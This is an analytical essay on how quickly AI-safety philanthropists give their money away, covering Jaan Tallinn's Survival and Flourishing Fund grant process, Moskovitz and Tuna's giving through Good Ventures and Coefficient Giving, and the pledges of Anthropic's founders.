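Some of Tallinn's other comments suggest that the difficulty is finding projects he can be confident will do good. Under the 2021 overview, he wrote that the possibility of harmful side effects can spoil the case for almost any project aimed at the long-term future, because such projects work through several steps of cause and effect. In 2024 he said that it is so common not to know whether a project will do good or harm that ones he can be confident in are "surprisingly rare". He does not seem to lack applicants, since he has described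 competition for SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested".

Where Tallinn gives also depends on which recipients are available. Asked why a European was spending so much in the United States, he cited the available options and, partly, history. When he became interested in AI safety, he said, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford.

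The "no plan" reply was one line in a comment thread, and Tallinn may have thought more about the question since. He has become more alarmed in public. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). But when he wrote the reply, his yearly minimum had just expired and he had set no date for giving the rest away, so there is no spend-down rate to measure his giving against. The only public commitment he mentioned for the future was the $10 million or more for SFF.

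### How rich Tallinn is

Estimates of Tallinn's wealth are much less reliable than the figures for his giving. They range from under $1 billion to well over $10 billion, mainly because they date from different times and some leave out his stake in Anthropic.

The oldest estimate of Tallinn's net worth, from 2019, is $900 million to $1 billion. It is the only estimate from near the start of the pledge. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, notes that it predates both Anthropic and the later rise in cryptocurrency, and offers its own guess of $3–10 billion or more. That range is too wide to produce a useful payout rate.

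Tallinn's investment in Anthropic then greatly increased his wealth. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei approached him while looking for investors in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), whose title means "How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire". The title points to the source of his present fortune, but he was already rich before he invested, since the 2019 estimate put his wealth close to a billion dollars.

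In September 2026 the Estonian business daily Äripäev put Tallinn first on its list of the country's richest people, with more than €10 billion, or about $11.5 billion. In Äripäev's radio discussion *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*, journalists, including two who compiled the list, said that Anthropic accounts for most of his wealth. They thought he could reach €25–30 billion in 2027 if his investments kept doing well. The most recent valuation they had for Anthropic was close to $2 trillion, and one stressed that everything depended on the share price.

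That forecast soon looked high. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its valuation briefly passed $2 trillion that day but closed at $1.27 trillion, with the shares at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

The journalists' figure of €25–30 billion is about $29–35 billion. If all of it were Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation, Tallinn would own roughly 1.5–1.7% of the company. At the first day's closing valuation, that stake would be worth about $18–22 billion. This is probably too high, because the journalists' figure also included his other investments and assumed that they would keep growing. A reasonable but rough guess for his fortune in late 2026 is $10–20 billion.

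Even an accurate estimate would soon be out of date. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed 13% lower. A 1.5% stake would have lost nearly $3 billion in value that day, about nineteen times what Tallinn gave during his entire pledge.

Much less is public about his cryptocurrency. He could meet the pledge with any asset, so it doesn't show that he held at least 100,000 ether. If Anthropic makes up most of his wealth, his cryptocurrency must be a minority of it, and a pledge tied to ether would now track only a small part of what he owns. If he had renewed the pledge on the same terms, gains from Anthropic would not have increased the amount he owed.

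## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns Tallinn's money into grants

Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a website that organises donations and publishes recommendations. SFF distributes no grants itself. Outside evaluators called recommenders judge the applications, and Tallinn decides what to pay and supplies the money.

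Tallinn was the only funder in the main rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026, though some earlier rounds had more than one. Part of the money goes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out on the donor's advice. A transfer into that fund is not yet an endpoint grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company whose main client is Tallinn, pays the grants to businesses.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, each round has four to twelve recommenders, chosen with the funders' agreement. Twelve took part in 2025, and nine of them, including the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, let SFF publish their names. The funders always have the final say and can pay for projects that the recommenders as a group did not endorse.

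### From judgements to sums

SFF's method is called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Each recommender reads applications and states, for each applicant, how much good the first dollar would do and how the value of further dollars falls as the grant grows. Economists call this a marginal utility function. Tallinn fills in similar functions for the recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software then simulates how the money would be spent if he deferred to them in different proportions.

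Suppose a funder has $400,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. They score the value of a dollar to three applicants, in slices of $100,000:

| Applicant | Ana's scores for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd slice | Ben's scores for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd slice |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 4 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Training course | 7, 6, 3 | 6, 5, 2 |
| Law group | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 3 |

If the funder lets each recommender direct $200,000, the software spends Ana's share on the two slices she values most, both for the lab, and all of Ben's on the law group. The training course gets nothing, although both recommenders think well of it.

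Now suppose the funder trusts Ana more and lets her direct $300,000. Her third slice goes to the training course, because its score of 7 is higher than the lab's remaining 4. Ben's $100,000 goes to the law group. The simulation gives the lab $200,000, and the training course and the law group $100,000 each. The funder might then halve the law group's grant before paying anything.

A real round has many more applicants, and the recommenders revise their scores as they argue over a series of meetings. But the example shows why a project with one enthusiast can beat one that everybody quite likes. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says this is deliberate, and that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

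Averaging the scores first would change the result. The training course would average 6.5 and 5.5 on its first two slices and receive $200,000, while the lab and the law group would get $100,000 each. In 2024 SFF added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that does this averaging and directs a share of the money alongside the real evaluators.

In 2025 that simulated evaluator accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, had modest support from several sides, and the simulated evaluator accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for it. Support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, came almost entirely from one specialised track, whose three recommenders accounted for $1.56 million of its $1.61 million.

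Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* mentions in passing that the simulator has a "hold funding" option for Tallinn. This presumably lets him compare each application with keeping the money, and stop granting when the next grant looks less valuable than waiting. A funder who expected money to stop mattering in two years would put a very low value on holding it.

### How long a round takes

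A round takes six to eight months from its launch to the announcement of recommendations, and payment follows. According to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, applications for the main round closed on 22 April, with recommendations expected in September and payment before the end of the year. Someone who applied on the last day could expect to wait about five months for a decision and up to eight for the money. For the climate round, which closed on 10 June, payment could come as late as the end of March 2027, nearly ten months after the deadline.

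Eight months is not unusually slow for philanthropy, but it is a third of the time left for a donor who expects AGI in two years. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* puts the average wait for a decision on a charitable grant at more than six months. Its creator, Lightcone Infrastructure, helped develop SFF's software and now offers related technology to other funders.

SFF has also gone from two rounds a year between 2020 and 2023 to one main round a year since 2024. It moves late applications to the next round, so a group that misses a deadline now waits an extra year instead of about six months. If SFF repeated its 2026 calendar in 2027, a group that applied in May 2026 would get its decision in September 2027.

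In 2023 Tallinn funded a separate, faster programme called Lightspeed Grants. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, it aimed to answer applicants within 60 days and to handle urgent requests sooner. At Tallinn's request, SFF included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in the total for its second 2023 round. Evaluators have therefore been able to grant millions of dollars of his money on a much shorter schedule, although a quick first answer leaves less time to compare applicants.

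### Speculation grants

SFF's own fast route is the speculation grant. About 20 volunteers began making these grants in 2022 with a combined budget of about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, there were about 40 of these "speculators", including Yudkowsky, with a combined budget of about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn.

A speculator can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request. Most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. A charity usually receives the money about 20 business days after approval, but checks at the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Companies also have to pass background checks, which take one to three months.

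The grant is an advance on whatever the full round later recommends. SFF subtracts the early grant from the round's total recommendation and recommends paying the difference, or nothing if the early grant was larger. In 2025, for example, the biosecurity group SecureBio got $20,000 early and a total recommendation of $754,000, leaving $734,000 to come. The Secure AI Project got $520,000 early, but the round recommended only $383,000, so it kept the $520,000 and got nothing more.

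Speculators have a reason to be careful as well as quick, because their future budgets depend on how the full round rates their choices. SFF gives the example of a speculator with $200,000 who approves a $50,000 grant, which the recommenders later judge to be worth $33,000 of the round's most valuable dollars. If the sum Tallinn sets aside to refill budgets is three times the total rated value of all such grants, the speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to spend next time. None of this money belongs to the speculator personally. Tallinn can expand the programme by returning more than the speculators spent.

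Even so, most of the money still goes through the slower process. In the 2024 round, about $4.8 million of the $19.9 million total (24%) had already gone out as speculation grants when SFF announced its recommendations. In 2025, it was $6.7 million of $34.9 million (19%).

An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure that the recommenders will consider the application, and more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one. Many of the 2025 grants were for only $10,000 to $40,000, which may cover a month or so of a small team's costs.

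The speculators seem to have had enough money to make larger advances but chose not to. They had about $20 million in February 2025, while SFF's figures for that year's round include about $7.7 million in speculation grants, counting some not yet paid. They may have spent some of the rest on groups that the round didn't recommend. Perhaps they kept the advances small because a large grant that the recommenders later rated poorly would have cost them much of their budget.

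### Matching pledges

Since 2025, some of the money has also come through matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to match other donors' gifts to a particular group at a set rate, up to a limit. He gives three dollars for every dollar they donate at a rate of 3x, and fifty cents at 0.5x.

Applicants choose whether to accept part of their funding as a matching pledge. Those who agreed in 2025 got a boost in the S-process, because the software also counted the good that the outside donations would do. Applicants who accept may get a larger grant, but the amount is less certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took $1.39 million of its recommendation as a matching pledge. To collect it all, it would need to raise $464,000 elsewhere if each outside dollar were matched with $3, or about $2.8 million if each were matched with 50 cents.

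SFF wants its matching pledges to bring in new donors and make groups less dependent on Tallinn. The pledges also make his own pace of giving harder to measure. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was conditional on matching, so the round could pay out anywhere from about $25 million to $35 million, depending on how much the applicants raised. A donor in a hurry might prefer to pay immediately, but if a pledge persuades others to give this year instead of in five years, it speeds up the field's funding even though it delays Tallinn's.

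### What the rounds have distributed

Before each round, SFF publishes an estimate of the round's total funding. The figures below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its pages on the 2025 and 2026 rounds. The later totals are amounts SFF expected to be distributed, so they include some money that might never be paid out.

| Round | Estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
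| 2019, fourth quarter | $1–2M | $2.01M |
| 2020, first half | $0.8–1.5M | $1.82M |
| 2020, second half | $2.5–3M | $3.63M |
| 2021, first half | $9–10M | $9.76M |
| 2021, second half | $8–12M | $9.61M |
| 2022, first half | $5–10M | $8.06M |
| 2022, second half | $8M | $10M |
| 2023, first half | $10M | $21M |
| 2023, second half | $9–21M | $21.29M |
| 2024, main round | $5–15M | $19.86M |
| 2024, AI hardware round | $1–4M | $4.1M |
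| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.92M |
| 2026, all rounds | $20–40M | Results due September–November 2026 |

Nine of the twelve rounds up to 2025 had totals above their estimated range, three of them only barely, and none had a total below it. The second round of 2023 arguably doesn't belong among the nine, because without the Lightspeed money its total would have been $11.67 million, well inside the range.

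Recommenders can evidently exceed the estimates. In 2025 the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, had an estimate of $2–4 million and recommended $13.99 million. The three in the Fairness Track, which aims to spread AI's benefits and control over it more widely, had the same estimate and recommended only $1.8 million. Tallinn accepted a much larger total than SFF had announced, which suggests that he gives more when evaluators find more they want to fund. He may also keep the estimates low so that he won't have to disappoint applicants if his assets fall in value.

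The totals were $42.3 million in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $34.9 million in 2025. Tallinn's own total for 2024 was $51 million, so the drop that year doesn't mean he gave less. Some grants from the last 2023 round may have gone out in 2024, and he also gives outside the rounds. In 2024, for instance, SFF set up an Initiative Committee to make grants without waiting for applications.

The rounds up to 2025 add up to about $146 million, close to the $150 million that Estonian World reported. Tallinn did not supply all of it. The two 2020 rounds came to $5.4 million, more than the $4.3 million he reported giving that year, so other funders probably supplied part of the 2020 money, unless the difference is only due to timing.

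SFF's grants are fairly small. It listed nearly 90 recommendations in 2025, averaging roughly $390,000. The largest, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. At the average size, giving away $1 billion a year would take more than 2,500 grants. Tallinn could make larger grants, but SFF's process has mostly served organisations that could not have used them.

### Climate, animals and human enhancement

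In 2024 SFF ran its first single-theme round, which funded work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". These are secure components in AI chips that could enforce rules on how people use the chips or prove that users are following those rules. The three themes for 2026 are climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, each with a budget of $2–4 million.

Together they make up $6–12 million of the $20–40 million planned for the year, or 30%. This seems an odd use of money for someone who thinks AGI is probably years away, not decades. Cutting carbon emissions takes a long time to bring benefits, and a donor who expected AI to transform or destroy civilisation by 2030 would have little reason to start on it now.

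SFF says it chose the themes partly because it wants to support a wider variety of organisations and causes, and partly because its organisers believe that compassion is essential for a future in which humans and other sentient beings do well. It also gives a separate reason for each theme, and some of these reasons fit a short timeline better than others.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's case for its animal welfare round fits a short AGI timeline well. The fund argues that the moral ideas people adopt now could influence the values developers build into AI, so how humans treat animals today may affect how AI later treats all sentient life. If this is right, AGI in three years would make the work more urgent. But the round is also open to projects unrelated to AI, such as improvements to farming technology, and the argument supports these less strongly.

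SFF supports human enhancement because it believes that AI could replace the human species and that better minds and bodies would give people another way to keep up. Whether enhancement would help depends heavily on timing. A drug that sharpened adults' thinking might help within a few years, if one could be found. Any technique that changed embryos would take about twenty years to produce an adult. In its announcement, SFF asks what the next century of enhancement might look like, which is hard to reconcile with a plan built around 2030.

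Climate change is the hardest of the three to reconcile with short timelines. SFF says that AI's effect on the environment is tiny today but could become much larger "over the coming decades", for better or worse. It chose to focus on carbon emissions partly because they are easy to measure. The round is open to work on alternative energy, carbon capture and ecosystem restoration, whether or not it involves AI. Funding this work makes most sense if AGI is a long way off, or if people will still need to fix the climate after it arrives.

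The themes therefore suggest that SFF is not planning for a single early date. That would be reasonable for Tallinn, whose stated view leaves a 10–50% chance that AGI takes decades or never comes. SFF's reasons don't indicate that anyone used this range to set the budget, although the 30% share for slower causes is its midpoint.

The reasons come from the organisers, and Tallinn may not share them, although he is paying for the rounds. He has funded work outside AI before and may simply care about animals and the climate.

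## Moskovitz and Tuna's plan to give everything away in their lifetimes

Moskovitz and Tuna have promised to give their money away before they die, but they have never published a yearly minimum like Tallinn's. In 2024, they gave roughly ten times as much as he did.

When Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, they committed to giving away at least half of their fortune. Three years later, someone on Quora asked Moskovitz what it feels like to be a billionaire. He replied that the money "belongs to the world" and added, "We intend not to have much left when we die." Cha (2014), in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, quoted that answer and reported that the couple had made 61 grants worth nearly $45 million in about three years, while *Forbes* put Moskovitz's fortune at $8.1 billion. The couple hoped eventually to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

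Moskovitz and Tuna have since raised the share they plan to give from half to everything, but they have never set an earlier deadline. In 2015 their advisers described the goal as giving away "the vast majority" of the wealth during the couple's lifetimes and leaving no endowment. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, changed this to "virtually all". In *A Letter From Our Founders*, Moskovitz and Tuna promise to continue until the last dollar is gone, but they don't mention a date or their lifetimes.

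### Why they saved most of the money at first

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) explains how much the partners thought the couple should give while the project was young. The partners set a yearly budget of 5% of the available capital.

They chose 5% because it was the legal minimum for private foundations, although most of the couple's money was not yet in one. It was also about what they expected the investments to earn after inflation, so giving at that rate would keep the fortune roughly the same size. They planned to raise the percentage once they had enough staff and knowledge to evaluate more grants. Eventually the couple would reach "peak giving", a rate that would use up the money within their lifetimes.

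Each grant also had to look clearly better than giving the same money to some of the world's poorest people. Even then, GiveWell did not want Good Ventures to pay for everything, because other donors would lose their reason to contribute. It recommended that Good Ventures fully fund the most valuable needs of GiveWell's top charities, but cover only half of the total need that met this standard.

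AGI dates played no part in this reasoning. GiveWell was worried about a shortage of staff and knowledge, and about discouraging other donors.

A year later, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Surprisingly, he used this as a reason to save.

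Karnofsky compared a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities in 2016 with the "last dollar", which the couple would save and spend at the end of their giving. He imagined four ways the last dollar might be far more valuable. The couple's advisers might come to put much more weight on the far future, or on animals. A cause such as AI safety or pandemic prevention might need billions. Or something nobody had thought of might come up.

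As a rough illustration, he gave each possibility an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a dollar to the top charities. The chance of at least one coming true is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Even if the saved dollar did no good in the other 66% of cases, it would still do about 1.7 times as much good on average (0.34 × 5). Karnofsky called his conclusion very tentative and unstable, and he kept the 5% budget.

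The AI part of this argument depends on getting enough warning, and ten of Karnofsky's 20 years have now passed. He had seen few good ways to spend money on AI safety, but thought that transformative AI might look imminent several years later, when there could be billions of dollars' worth of opportunities. Savings would be very useful if the warning came five or ten years ahead and safety groups could grow quickly, but with only one year's warning, much of the money would probably arrive too late.

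The couple also gave much less than the budget allowed. For 2015, GiveWell recommended $44.4 million for its top charities, and Karnofsky put the comparable total for Open Philanthropy's other grants at under $20 million. A 5% budget would have been about $400 million, based on the *Forbes* estimate from the year before. Karnofsky expected the 2016 total to be much higher but still well under budget. Raising the 5% limit would therefore not have made them give faster.

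### From a budget to grants

Good Ventures and its advisers divide the money among causes before anyone chooses most individual grants. They do this partly because, according to Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, ten times as much money for a single cause might do only twice as much good. This applies to AI safety too, so even a donor who considers it the most urgent cause might not want to give it everything.

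Karnofsky described how the process worked in 2016. The leadership reviewed the split between causes about once a year and normally kept to it until the next review. They were slow to cut a cause's funding, so that grantees could plan, but more willing to increase it quickly. Staff assigned to each cause proposed grants, and the leadership approved those that seemed useful and reasonably cost-effective by that cause's standards. These approvals are formally recommendations, which Good Ventures can turn down.

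A change in the overall budget affects some causes much sooner than others. Proven health charities can often use more money straight away to reach more people. In 2022 Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to allocate $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, but reduced this to $350 million after the stock market fell.

By contrast, Berger wrote that the size and number of good opportunities had until then been the main limit on spending for causes that protect the long-term future, including AI safety. Through 2022, about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding had gone to these causes. If Moskovitz had doubled the AI budget in 2019 because he thought AGI was near, his advisers might not have known how to spend the extra money.

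By early 2025, the technical AI safety team no longer lacked useful research ideas to fund and was limited mainly by a shortage of money and talented people, Berger explained in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The team published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster. Its grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, received a single grant of $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

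New organisations take much longer to absorb money. In 2019 the funder made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. The grant was very successful, but the results took years, and a donor who expected AGI in 2028 couldn't count on repeating that success with a new organisation in time.

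Berger wrote in the letter that his grantmakers could spend their limited time either giving more to existing groups or helping to start new ones that might use much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. He hoped AI giving would rise a lot in 2026 but would accept slower growth that year if it allowed more growth later. That tradeoff makes sense if AGI is five years away but is risky if it's one or two years away.

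He wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had, and that rapid progress increasingly looked like the default. Coefficient was also building a team, under Claire Zabel, to prepare for AGI arriving early. So AGI timelines now influence how the couple's main adviser plans, although it still spreads its AI grants across projects that seem useful in many futures.

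### The narrowing of 2024

On 14 June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some kinds of work and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving in the areas that remained.

Good Ventures said the reason was a lack of attention, not money. While working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, it had added many causes in a couple of years, and each took more of its leaders' time and energy than they had planned for. They now wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to and had time to engage with.

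Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff. It accepted that it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities for impact, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

The cuts included work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Good Ventures also declined to start funding research on whether AI systems could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

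Some critics doubted the explanation. They asked why a small grant for research on digital minds would take more of the leaders' attention than one for technical AI safety, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying the couple didn't value the work. Moskovitz's replies suggest that the critics were partly right. He said that he spent some energy on nearly every cause and found this harder when he lacked conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had considered for a long time without becoming convinced. He preferred to let somebody who felt strongly about it take over.

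Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that the field should never have depended so heavily on one funder. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to support his work on attracting other large donors and had discouraged him from doing it. Moskovitz said he also wanted more funders and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, was gentler in *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes*. He had spent years asking rich people to give, almost always without success. He thought the couple deserved far more praise than criticism, though he probably disagreed with the narrowing. He had a personal stake on both sides, since Good Ventures had been the main funder of several projects he co-founded but was now unlikely to fund his current research group, Forethought.

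The narrowing barely affected the couple's total giving, which rose sharply the following year. In October 2025 Good Ventures reversed part of it and became open again to work on digital minds. But the episode shows that the couple's pace depends on their comfort with the results as well as on money. Good Ventures ran into this limit while trying to give faster, and more staff at Coefficient would not necessarily remove it.

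### What they have given each year

Most of the published yearly totals are for Open Philanthropy or Coefficient, which also advises other donors. In earlier years nearly all of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

| Year | All causes | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $298M | $63M |
| 2020 | $271M | $15M |
| 2021 | Over $400M | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | Over $650M | No comparable figure |
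| 2023 | Over $700M expected | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | Roughly $650–700M | $46M for technical work alone |
| 2025 | Over $1bn | About $400M, including $157M for technical work |
| 2026 | On track for $2bn in September | $1bn expected |

The 2019 and 2020 figures come from Dillon's *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources* (2021). The 2023 figure is Berger's forecast from May of that year. The 2024 total is an estimate based on Coefficient Giving's statement that its giving rose by more than 50% in 2025.

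The broader AI safety figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field. It calculated the $400 million for 2025 by adding up public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. The total may include some work outside AI, because one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, and it leaves out any grants Coefficient didn't publish. The $1 billion expected for 2026 is less reliable, because it would be half of everything Coefficient was on track to give, and Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically.

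The AI safety figures don't rise steadily before 2025. AI grants fell by three-quarters between 2019 and 2020, while the total fell by only 9%. A few large grants can easily cause a swing like this, so one year's figure is weak evidence of how urgent the couple thought AI was.

The couple's total giving seems to have been nearly flat from 2022 to 2024. In February 2023, Moskovitz said that his timelines had shortened and that he expected spending on long-term risks to rise. That spending may have risen even though the total barely changed. The assets the couple had available for giving had also lost almost half their value in 2022, which may have held the total down. Their total giving did not visibly speed up until about two years after his comment.

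The published figures for 2025 appear to conflict. Coacci reported that the couple gave more than $600 million. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion, including over $200 million from other donors, which would leave about $800 million from the couple.

Different accounting years probably explain most of the gap. The Good Ventures Foundation's tax return, Form 990-PF, covers July to June, so fiscal 2025 would have ended in June 2025. Coacci also wrote before Open Philanthropy changed its name that November, too early for anyone to have a total for the calendar year. If giving grew quickly in the second half of 2025, both figures can be right. Coefficient may also have counted some grants before Good Ventures paid them.

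### $10 billion or $20 billion

Estimates of the couple's wealth differ mainly because some include the money in their foundation, Good Ventures, and others don't. The $20 billion in Coacci's headline combines Moskovitz's own $10 billion, which came from Facebook and Asana, with the $10 billion in Good Ventures. The couple has some additional money in donor-advised funds.

The larger figure is the right one for measuring how fast they give, and the smaller one can be very misleading. Estimates of the couple's net worth fell from between $22 billion and $25 billion in 2021 to $10 billion in 2025. Part of that drop came from falling markets, and some of it may be money they moved from their own accounts to their foundation, so it doesn't show that they gave away more than half of their fortune in four years.

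That move increased the amount the foundation is legally required to give. Most of the money was outside the foundation in 2015, so the 5% minimum annual payout had little effect. With $10 billion inside, the foundation has to distribute roughly $500 million a year. If all of the $600 million or more that Coacci reported came from the foundation, the couple were giving only a little more than the law required.

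Their fortune has also grown faster than they have given it away. It was about $8 billion in 2014 and about $20 billion in 2025, even though they have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, most of it since 2014.

### The Anthropic stake

Even $20 billion may leave out a large asset, the couple's stake in Anthropic. They transferred it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit, according to the *New York Times* article that Jacobine reposted. The article said the stake would be worth billions of dollars by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026. Coacci had put it at $500 million in 2025 and described the recipient as a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns.

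There is no public evidence that the nonprofit has granted any of this money. It may have made grants without announcing them, and outsiders cannot check its tax records because they don't know which organisation it is. "Reinvest" could mean buying other investments or paying for charitable work. The shares were also harder to sell before Anthropic went public.

The transfer affects the couple's incentives, because Moskovitz can call on Anthropic to slow down without losing his own money if its shares fall. It is much weaker evidence of their pace of giving. If they can still decide or strongly influence where the money goes, it should be counted with the rest of their charitable capital. If the stake were worth $5 billion, their total would be about $25 billion instead of $20 billion, and the same gifts would be a smaller share of it. If they have given up control, the transfer was one of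 their largest gifts, but the money still hasn't visibly reached anyone working on AI safety.

### What forecasters expected in 2021

The couple's slow start led Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, to write a series of questions for Metaculus. In *Predicting Open Phil Grants* (2021), he noted that Open Philanthropy was granting about $280 million a year, just over 1% of the couple's net worth. They had said they wanted to give their fortune away in their lifetimes, so he wanted an estimate of when the spending would rise.

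When Dillon summarised the forecasts, fifteen people had predicted when Good Ventures would first donate 5% of Moskovitz's wealth in a single year. They put a 25% chance on this happening by 2029, a 50% chance on 2036 or earlier, and a 25% chance on after 2040 or never. Dillon concluded that forecasters did not expect the couple to start shrinking their fortune until the 2030s at the earliest. The median forecast for total grants in 2030 was about $900 million, which is less than even a 4% return on the $24.3 billion the couple had at the time of the summary.

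No resolution of the 5% question appears to be public, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as Moskovitz's wealth. Gifts of $600 million are 6% of the $10 billion he holds personally, so on a literal reading Good Ventures passed the threshold by 2025, at least four years before the dates to which forecasters gave most of their probability. The percentage is that high partly because he had moved money into the foundation, which reduced his personal holdings. As a share of the full $20 billion, $600 million is 3% and $800 million is 4%.

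A market crash can also push the percentage above the threshold without any change of plan. If the couple's fortune fell from about $24 billion to $12 billion during 2022, that year's $650 million in giving was less than 3% of their wealth in January and more than 5% of their wealth in December.

If the couple's fortune is $20 billion, they would need to give $1 billion in a year to reach 5%. They may reach it in 2026. Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion that year, and the couple would have to provide only half of that, compared with the roughly four-fifths they provided in 2025. If their fortune has grown since 2025, though, they would need to give more.

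The other forecasts were too low, especially for AI. The median forecast for grants to all causes in 2025 was $489 million, and the actual total was more than twice that. For AI risk, the median was $64 million, and forecasters saw only a 10% chance of more than $220 million. The digest's estimate is about $400 million. Only six to ten people answered each question about a particular cause, so their answers are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they do show that AI safety giving grew much faster than some attentive outsiders had expected.

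In an earlier Metaculus question, *When will the Open Philanthropy Project have donated a total* (2020), the median prediction of 23 forecasters was that grants of Good Ventures' money would reach $7 billion in May 2034. The couple had given more than $5 billion by early 2026, so at $800 million a year they would reach $7 billion by about mid-2028.

### "Approach a spend-down rate"

In 2026 Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient had been able to work with more donors in recent years, "as Dustin and I approach a spend-down rate". She did not say what the rate was, how close they were to it or when they wanted the money to run out. The couple do not appear to have published a target date or percentage elsewhere.

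GiveWell's 2015 plan was for giving to rise until it would use up the money within the couple's lifetimes, and in 2024 Good Ventures used "spend-down" for the rate it was working towards. Tuna most likely meant the same goal, in which case a spend-down rate would exhaust the fortune over perhaps forty years.

Open Philanthropy came closest to setting a public target in 2022, when it aimed to roughly double its 2021 grants that year, to about $800 million, and triple them by 2025, to about $1.2 billion. It reached about $650 million in 2022. After the couple's assets fell, Berger wrote that it no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. The 2025 total came fairly close to the old target, but only because other donors had joined. The couple's own share was about double the 2021 level.

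Open Philanthropy dropped the target because the couple had less money. Berger announced the change in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release and three months after Moskovitz had said his own timelines were shorter, but he didn't mention AGI timelines when he explained it. Like Tallinn's pledge, the couple's planned giving changed with the price of their assets.

They now appear to want to give faster. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she regretted how slowly they had acted on lead poisoning. They identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but waited, partly for more research, while children suffered irreversible harm. She said they regularly remind themselves that uncertainty need not mean inaction and "move faster to spend down our resources". In March 2026, Coefficient Giving described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate" and planned to hire about 70 people that year.

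## Donors whose money comes from AI companies or cryptocurrency

Anthropic's seven co-founders owe their fortunes to AI, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna made most of their money from social media and office software. The co-founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. They have promised to give away shares worth about $112 billion at the November listing price, more than five times Moskovitz and Tuna's roughly $20 billion.

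### What the founders have forecast

Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. This is a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026, but might take much longer.

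He gave a similar forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay in which he also described the founders' pledge. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away (January 2027 to January 2028) or considerably further off.

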